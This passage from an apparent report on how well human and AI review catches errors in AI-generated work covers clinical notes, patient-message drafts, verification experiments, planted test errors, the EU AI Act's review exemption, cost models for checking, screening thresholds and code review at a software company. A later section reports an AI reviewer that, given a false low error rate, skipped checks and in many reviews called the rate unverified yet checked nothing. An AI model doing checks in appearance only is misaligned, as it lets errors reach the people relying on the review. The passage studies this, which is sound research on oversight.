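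Some physicians apparently skimmed the notes or did not read them at all. Transcriptionists marked inaudible words with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, but 16 of the 217 signed notes still had the blank. In three of those, the missing word was clinically significant. The blanks were easy to spot, so the physicians must have either not read the notes carefully or seen the blanks and not filled them in.

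Other errors were much harder to see. One patient was to take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which turned an optional dose into a regular one but left text that still read like a normal prescription. Both the transcriptionist and the physician let the change through.

That example is closer to what a language model would write than most speech-recognition errors are. Speech-recognition software produced "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", and in another note turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". Errors like these stand out or clash with the sentence around them. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of them might catch far fewer of the invented but well-written findings in an AI scribe's note.

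The true number of remaining errors is probably somewhat higher than measured. The people who prepared the reference transcripts used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide, so they may have repeated some of the same mistakes. On a sample of notes, each of the two annotators also missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. Neither problem could explain such a large fall in errors.

### How completely clinicians check

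Reviewers can catch faults only in the drafts they check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of the 126, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these 56 estimated that they checked 70% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

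Thirty-six of the 56 users (64%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many they missed. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check a smaller share of outputs, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). The survey can't establish whether trust led to less checking or whether checking less gave users fewer chances to lose their trust.

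The 70% is a form of coverage. If clinicians chose the outputs to check at random, even perfect checking would leave 30% of the defects in the record. They probably check the riskier documents first, which would reduce that share. But they may also have overstated how much they check, since responsible clinicians are supposed to read line by line. Fewer than half of the staff invited to take the survey responded.

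*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. About 41% of these users said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of notes. A low correction rate could mean good notes or poor checking. In the census by Fox and colleagues, reviews using the less strict instruction found faults in nearly all of the sampled notes, so doctors who correct only a tenth of their notes are presumably leaving many smaller faults uncorrected.

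Checking may also become more work as people use these tools. O'Kane and colleagues report that in several studies of deployed AI scribes, notes became longer while the share of text that clinicians typed themselves fell. Reviewers then have more to read and remember less of it because they wrote less of it themselves.

### Whether reviewers must supply the correction

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised experiment on 2,784 people in the United States to separate the effect of the task's design from the habits of the people doing it, which surveys can't do. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect greenhouse-gas emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the statements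 themselves to imitate common model errors.

They varied three things:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, of which four had a wrong suggestion.

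Participants who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore acted like a higher threshold on a classifier. If a missed defect is much worse than a false alarm, it may be better for the first reviewer only to flag passages and for someone else to correct them.

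Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a clear difference. It is surprising that the first suggestions didn't, given the mammogram experiment, in which the system began with ten correct answers. But that experiment did not vary the system's first answers, so its readers might have followed the advice just as closely without ten correct ones at the start.

What mattered most was the kind of error:

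| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two confused numbers | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the written rules for the task | 31% |

For the first two kinds, the reviewer only had to compare the statement with the table below it, but for the third, the reviewer had to apply a rule shown at the bottom of the screen. The same difficulty caused false alarms. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct suggestion, because recognising that it was correct required knowing about two ways of reporting emissions from electricity.

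People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall than enthusiasts. They rejected more correct suggestions, but caught enough additional errors to more than make up for it. The study had measured attitudes a week earlier, in fewer than half of the participants. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect their accuracy. Making reviewers more suspicious might therefore lead them to reject more correct suggestions without catching more errors.

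Overall, the participants were not very accurate. They would have scored 57% by rejecting every suggestion. The participants were online workers judging emissions tables, but the pattern of errors probably applies more widely, because catching the third kind takes knowledge as well as attention.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Putting the source beside each claim should make the second step easier. The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. The transcriptionists, who had the recordings, removed most of the errors in dictated notes. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' experiment with fabricated academic summaries, readers told true from false much better when a panel showed how many claims had support. But the panel was always correct, and readers didn't have to judge the support themselves. Beck and colleagues' participants had the source table in front of them and still missed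 about one in five of the simplest errors.

The experiment had no comparison group without the table, so it can't show how much the source helped, but it does show that access to the evidence is not enough. A citation can discourage checking if the reviewer takes its presence as proof, and Onweller and colleagues found that many working links did not support the claims beside them. An interface that displays the relevant passage would at least expose that mismatch. Jarmak (2026) also notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers can appear ineffective when the interface hid the evidence they needed, so a low catch rate is not always the reviewer's fault.

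Forming a view before seeing the draft should protect reviewers from being anchored by it. A clinician could write down the diagnosis, the drugs and the agreed next steps, then open the note and compare. The list would also help the clinician spot omissions. Model reviewers found more omissions when they listed the facts first, but this may not hold for people. Sánchez proposes this order of work as part of a model of good reliance on AI but does not report a trial of it. Mammogram readers did better without AI on cancers it had missed, which suggests the method could help, but those readers did not give a verdict first and then see the prompt. The method also uses some of the time that the draft was meant to save.

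Raising the stakes has had mixed results. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and only the top tenth could win it, or because participants were already doing their best. In visual search, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helped people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency affected performance more. Telling reviewers that a missed drug error matters more than a missed typing error takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it won't fully compensate for drug errors being rare.

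Planted test errors have the best experimental support, though the evidence again comes from visual search. Airport scanners in many countries already insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one block of trials, the researchers added displays that always contained a target, and they pointed out the target after the student answered.

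In an experiment with 32 students, these additions raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking suggested that the students found more because they looked earlier at letters resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. They did not examine more letters before giving up. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two targets, and students got no better at finding the other. A reviewer who regularly sees planted dosing errors may therefore get better at checking doses but not at noticing a missing allergy.

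A further experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it. Feedback is still useful in practice because it shows reviewers what they missed.

Other studies give reasons for caution about planted errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. A team that already has two independent readers may gain little from planted errors.

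Planting errors also takes a lot of reviewers' time. In the experiments with two targets, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted displays to 150 ordinary ones, so a quarter of the displays the students examined were tests. Reviewers of long documents could hardly accept that, and a smaller share might help less. The team also needs to make sure that a planted error never reaches a user. It can list the planted errors and remove any that remain before release, or use separate test documents that the system can't send.

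Slower responses didn't help in the visual-search research, which suggests that extra time alone won't make a review thorough. Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on right suggestions as on wrong ones, about 55 seconds each. People who took longer overall caught more errors when the researchers controlled for other differences, but they also raised more false alarms. Time still limits how much evidence a reviewer can look up, so a deadline that leaves no time to open the source rules out a proper check.

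### The EU exemption for reviewed text

European law gives human review a legal effect, regardless of what share of errors it catches. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. An AI-written news report on an election would normally need this disclosure, but a clinical note would not because it isn't published.

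The exemption requires both that the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report without the label if its editor reads it, approves it and takes responsibility for it. A check by another model would not count as human review, however many errors it found.

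The Act does not define "human review" or "editorial control". The word "process" suggests something more deliberate than clicking an approval button, but the article doesn't specify whether the reviewer must check the facts, open the sources or read the whole text. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require the publisher to measure that share. Under this wording, an editor who misses every planted error in a test could still provide the review that exempts a text from labelling.

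An organisation that relies on the exemption should still expect to have to show that a review took place and who was responsible. Failing to label text that needs it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not settle what records a publisher must keep, because the Act leaves the practical details to guidelines from the European Commission. A record of the reviewer's name and the time of approval would prove that someone approved the text, but not that they checked it carefully, since physicians signed the 16 notes that had blanks in them.

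## What review costs and which outputs should get it

Review uses computing power and reviewers' time, and it makes users wait. It also blocks some sound outputs, and someone has to repair the defective ones it finds. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those defects would have done if released.

Computing can be a small part of the cost of review, as with guards that reuse the main model's calculations, but it adds up when one output goes through many checks. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured three systems in which several AI agents take turns working on a task. Choosing the next agent and reviewing intermediate work used 31.7% to 43.5% of the tokens the language models processed.

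A review can also cost more than doing the work well in the first place. In one of Lijo's tests, a small Claude model drafted 20 financial briefs and a larger one reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs itself. The reviewer checked every figure and had nothing to correct, and neither method left an error in the final briefs.

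### Review time as a limit on speed

For professional work, the largest cost of review is usually the expert's time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, estimates how much of the time saved by AI goes into review. On the 220 tasks analyzed, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes.

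In the simplest scenario, the expert has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough:

speedup = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

Here H is the expert's working time, M the model's time, R the review time, and w the share of attempts that are good enough. For w, Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of GPT-5's attempts that other experts rated better than a human expert's work, which was 39%. The speedup is then 1.12, so the expert finishes in about 360 minutes instead of 404. With GPT-4o, whose share was 12.5%, the same procedure takes longer than working without AI. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39.

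Lijo points out that review time limits the speedup however good the model is. Even if every attempt were acceptable, generation and review would take 113.5 minutes, so the expert could work at most 3.56 times as fast. The 1.12 figure assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. Models have improved since GPT-5, but even if 80% of attempts were acceptable, the one-try speedup would be only 2.1.

The 109 minutes come from graders who were new to the task, so someone who commissioned the work might review it faster. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a defect, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged that about 3% of the GPT-5 attempts that lost to human work would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

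### Time spent editing patient-message drafts

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine ophthalmologists in India as they answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and telling the model what to change.

| Method | Share of drafts edited | Average time, all answers | Average time, edited drafts only |
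|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | – | 52.0 s | – |
| Direct editing | 24% | 27.9 s | 50.2 s |
| Editing by instruction | 35% | 46.4 s | 85.3 s |

With direct editing, nearly all the time saved came from drafts the doctors left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer, and editing by instruction took significantly longer. The doctors may have mainly edited the answers to harder questions, which would make editing seem slower than it is.

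Doctors did not always agree with the drafts they left unchanged. One kept advice to wait a week before washing the hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. Even so, other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch.

The saving was much smaller in live use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital. Physicians who kept at least a tenth of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for a blank reply. But they took 53 seconds to start, compared with 34, because they had more to read. The total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.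 When physicians discarded nearly all of a draft, the total was 171 seconds. Physicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may have differed in difficulty.

Other hospitals report similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covers 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health and found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that drafts shortened message turnaround at a New York health system by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

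The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The researchers estimated that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. A faster turnaround on answered messages doesn't account for the time staff spend reading drafts for the others. The researchers therefore suggest generating drafts only for the types of message where staff are likely to use them.

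Clinicians can find AI drafts helpful even when the drafts save no time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times did not change, but workload and exhaustion scores improved.

A review that leads to only a few small edits isn't necessarily quick. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed about 8.3% of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time saving. They were responsible for each whole report, so they still had to check all of it.

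Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The study behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and calculated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%, but the study did not time anyone.

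That figure is a poor guide to time because it weights additions and deletions equally, and deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the reduction was only 24%, because clinicians differ in what they would say.

But some of the missing content was important. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of drafts from models without special adaptation and in 36% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

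Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He thinks editing may take longer than writing if 75% of a draft needs changing, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30% needs changing. The timed studies are compatible with this, since the ophthalmologists saved time when drafts needed no changes and the Dutch physicians took longest when they discarded nearly everything.

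### The break-even defect cost

Time saved is only half of the comparison, because a faster process may let more defects through. Lijo combines the two in the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

Suppose an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The tool breaks even if each extra defect takes 18 / 0.03, or 600, minutes to deal with, because three such defects would use up the 1,800 minutes saved over 100 tasks. It saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes.

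Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% gave the right answer. With GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, a condition few clients would accept.

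A review stage reverses the calculation, since it takes time and removes defects. If reviewing and repairing take an average of six minutes per output and remove two defects per hundred outputs, review is worthwhile when preventing a defect is worth more than 300 minutes. Lijo leaves the reader to set that value, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide have very different consequences.

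### How long to check

Lijo also uses the cost of a defect to work out how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. With κ at 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of defects in five minutes and 86% in ten, so each minute achieves less than the one before.

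Suppose that a defect takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs 600 minutes if it escapes. Each catch then saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts is defective, the chance of finding a defect in the first moments of checking is about q/5 per minute, so a minute of checking saves about 590q/5, or 118q, minutes. This is more than the minute it takes only if q is above 1/118, or about 0.85%. In general, with repair time R and escape cost c, checking pays when the defect rate is above

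κ / (c − R)

As the reviewer continues, the share of drafts with an undiscovered defect falls to q × e^(−V/κ). Checking remains worthwhile until this share has also fallen to 0.85%, which takes

V = κ × ln(q / 0.0085)

minutes. At a defect rate of 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. Releasing these drafts unchecked would cost an average of 60 minutes each. With 12 minutes of checking, the average cost is about 18 minutes, including repairs and the defects that still escape.

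| Defect rate before review | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better generator saves review time, but the share of drafts released with a defect stays the same until review isn't worth doing at all. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking isn't worth it. That point depends on how hard defects are to find, how much harm they cause and how long repairs take, and a better generator changes none of these. If the defect rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but 0.85% of all drafts still go out with a defect. That share falls only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective and the reviewer skips review.

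By contrast, making defects easier to find can lower both the escape rate and the best checking time. If a better display of the sources halved the average search to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate would fall to 0.42%, and the best checking time at a 10% defect rate would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes.

The result depends on several assumptions besides the single defect: repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer knows the true defect rate, decides on a checking time in advance, and counts all the time lost to an escaped defect. That last assumption often fails because someone else usually deals with the consequences. A reviewer who loses only 60 of the 600 minutes would have no reason to check until the defect rate exceeded 10%.

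Some of the other assumptions matter less. If the reviewer stops after finding a defect, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are, so a better generator would slightly raise the escape rate. If the chance of finding a defect follows a different curve, the escape rate changes with the quality of the generator, and the formula for the checking time no longer holds.

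It is safer to overestimate the defect rate than to underestimate it. A reviewer who thinks that 1% of drafts are defective when the true rate is 10% will check each draft for less than a minute and release defects in 8.5% of them. This saves more than 11 minutes of review per draft but raises the average total loss by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes. By the rule of three, a team would need to audit about 350 drafts without finding a defect to justify skipping review altogether.

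### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked briefs containing nine financial figures. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

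In the main test, 30% of the 40 drafts had a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included lookups and no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews included no lookups, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values set in the instructions, skipping lookups saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

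The reviewer's decision not to check was reasonable given the 3% error rate it had been told, which is below the break-even rate. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through, including those in a third version of the test, came from reviews where it looked up no such line. The third version added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs, and in 26 of the 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% unverified but then checked nothing.

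In a separate test with true error rates, this reviewer looked up either no lines or all nine in 96% of reviews, rather than checking for gradually longer as the model predicts. The reviewer checked nothing in most reviews at an error rate of 2%, everything in about half at 5%, and everything in all reviews from 10% upwards. Because a full check caught every planted error, the test couldn't show whether the escape rate would stay constant, as the model predicts.

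The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions stated the costs. It did not test human reviewers, who have to guess the costs and may get tired or bored. The lesson for teams that use similar AI reviewers is that an outdated error rate in the instructions can make the reviewer stop checking.

### Random samples and risk tiers

When a team can't review everything, random sampling is the simplest way to choose what to review. It prevents few escapes, so it is mainly useful for auditing the outputs that another rule passes without review. A team that releases 10,000 outputs a week and audits 1% of them will have read 1,200 after 12 weeks. If it finds no defects, it can conclude that the escape rate is probably below about 0.25%.

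Risk tiers assign more review to outputs whose defects would cost more. Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how much the tiers should differ. The table uses the earlier search and repair times and an assumed defect rate of 5% in every tier. The three examples are hypothetical.

| Type of output | Cost of an escaped defect | Checking pays above | Best checking time | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
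| Internal slide | 30 min | 25% | None | 5% |
| Client report | 600 min | 0.85% | 8.9 min | 0.85% |
| Payment instruction | 6,000 min | 0.08% | 20.5 min | 0.08% |

If a defect would cost ten times as much, checking takes about 12 minutes longer, not ten times as long. The bigger difference is between the slide, which gets no routine review, and the other two outputs, so a team needs to be careful about what it puts in the lowest tier. An internal slide that ends up in a client presentation should move to the higher tier before release.

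Some harms, such as a wrong drug dose, can't be converted into minutes. For these, an organisation will usually set the highest escape rate it can accept and work out how much review that requires, regardless of the model's best checking time.

### Confidence thresholds and escalation

Outputs in the same tier can still differ in how likely they are to be wrong. With a confidence threshold, the system releases an output if, based on a score, it is probably sound, and sends it for review otherwise. If the score were an accurate probability of a defect, the team could use the break-even rate as the threshold and review every client report with more than a 0.85% chance of being wrong. Real scores are seldom that accurate, and a threshold misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, so the team has to choose the threshold by testing it on labelled outputs.

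The score can also come from a separate, cheap reviewer that screens every output and escalates the suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues give formulas for this arrangement. If a share π of outputs is defective, and the screen has a catch rate r and a false-alarm rate f, then

share escalated = πr + (1 − π)f

share that escapes the screen = π(1 − r)

Suppose that 5% of outputs are defective, and the screen flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It escalates 14% of all outputs (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) to a person, and another 0.5% are defective but not flagged. If the person spends ten minutes on each escalated output, review takes an average of 1.4 minutes per output, compared with ten if the person reviewed every output. About two-thirds of the escalated outputs will be sound.

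The 0.5% figure holds only if the person catches every escalated defect. If they miss one in five, another 0.9% of all outputs are released with defects, which is more than the screen missed. False alarms also limit how much review work a better generator can save. Even if only 1% of outputs were defective, the same screen would escalate 10.8% of all outputs.

The average cost of reviewing an output is the cost of the screen plus the cost of the second review multiplied by the share of outputs escalated to it. If 14% are escalated, screening first is cheaper than giving every output the second review as long as the screen costs less than 86% as much as the second review.

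Wang and colleagues tried this using Jev, a model that only chooses among fixed options, as the screen and a full language model to review whatever Jev escalated. They planted errors in AI agents' work on 150 mathematics problems and 150 programming tasks, and compared Jev with two other screens.

| Screen | Errors flagged, mathematics | Sound work flagged, mathematics | Errors flagged, programming | Sound work flagged, programming |
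|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| Full language model | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Small language model | 61.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

Screening with Jev used 24% to 29% fewer language-model tokens than screening with the full model on sound work, and 15% to 22% fewer on work with errors. The accuracy of the final answers differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The small language model was the worst screen. It missed about half of the errors but raised the fewest false alarms, so a team that compared only false alarms would have chosen it.

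A test like this can estimate r and f, but not the defect rate π, because the researchers decide how many errors to plant. Wang and colleagues point out that π has to be estimated from natural work. A team that uses the test's defect rate will wrongly forecast how many outputs its reviewers will receive.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Teams often choose a threshold because it worked well on past outputs, without knowing how well it will work on new ones. Conformal methods use labelled data to set a threshold that bounds the expected error rate on new outputs of the same kind.

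In one version, called conformal risk control, a team labels n outputs as sound or defective and tries thresholds from strict to lenient. For each threshold, it counts the defective outputs that the gate would have released. It then chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

(defective outputs released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable escape rate. With 500 labelled outputs and a limit of 5%, the gate may release up to 24 defective ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next, unseen output. Strict limits need a lot of labels. For a limit of 0.1%, the team would have to label at least 999 outputs and find a threshold that releases none of the defective ones.

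*LabourCrew* (2026) describes such a gate in a system of AI agents that answers questions about labour law. The gate had an error rate of 8.1%, which was within its target. A language model that decided directly which outputs to trust had an error rate of 14.7%, above the target. The authors call the gap real but moderate, and consider the gate's main advantage to be that it bounds the error rate at a chosen level, which the direct method does not do. The error rates alone don't show which gate is more useful, since a gate can make fewer errors by releasing fewer outputs.

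The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples and new outputs. It doesn't certify any single output, and an unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold that lets the escape rate exceed the limit. The escape rate can also be within the limit overall but far above it for one type of output, such as answers about a rarely used law.

In the version above, α limits defective releases as a share of all outputs, including those the gate holds back, so the defect rate among released outputs can be higher than α. If the gate releases only 20% of outputs, an escape rate of 4% means one in five released outputs is defective. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a gate with an uninformative score may stay within α by releasing almost nothing.

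The bound holds only if new outputs resemble the labelled ones. When the generating model, the instructions or the kind of request changes, both the bound and the correction for an imperfect judge need a new labelled sample.

The labels also have to be right. If the people who labelled the data overlooked omissions, a gate could meet its limit and still release notes with missing facts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses related methods to guarantee how often a model's judgments agree with people's. It warns against treating this as proof that a judgment is correct, and still recommends human oversight when the stakes are high.

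## What review has caught and missed in practice

Software developers keep better records of review than people in most professions. They usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before the author merges it into the shared program. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert it, which restores the earlier code. The records show who reviewed a change and, in some cases, what went wrong afterwards.

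### Code review under an order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of new pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

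The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each person had about twice as many to review, and the company passed much of the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
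| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with a written comment. The median reviewer still wrote about three of these a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment than before. Silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a sound change may need no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious faults. But the median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers who looked as closely as before would probably have found more to write about.

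After controlling for size, researchers found that pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The researchers think a shortage of reviewers explains the delay better than poor code does, although the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways their size doesn't show.

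Waiting times later fell across the company, but mostly because fewer changes waited for a careful reviewer. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and less in early 2026. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold for the slowest tenth was about 63 hours before the rise, peaked at 114 hours, and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

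### Why reverts are a coarse measure

A study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but its measures would miss many escaped defects. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate would be a poor measure of quality, because more lenient review also lets more changes through.

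Reverts are more informative because they happen after release. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts. The share of reverts would therefore fall by about a fifth, but the number of reverts, which is what affects users of the software, would rise.

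A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo all of that change. Developers often write a new pull request to fix the bug instead. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code, and others may have cleared a backlog of old faults. The researchers couldn't separate the two because they had no data from the company's bug tracker.

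They did check what authors worked on in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. But this test would miss faults that took a month to appear, faults that a colleague repaired, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the AI to write it. They found that AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written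 ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

### A survey of 2,590 developers

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of these developers, 82% had used AI for review, which is supposed to help people keep up with the growing amount of code. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier.

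Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, with a small correlation of 0.16. Interviews with 24 developers suggest that heavy workloads led people to adopt AI review, not that AI review made their work harder. One developer said he wrote his review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. The survey therefore can't show how these developers would have managed without AI.

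Among the developers, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their own reviews and 4% that it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% slower. Reviewers who are a little faster can still fall behind if the number of changes grows more, so these opinions are compatible with the lack of a link between using AI and keeping up. The opinions may also be wrong, since the physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages had thought the drafts were safe. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and Newman and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers found.

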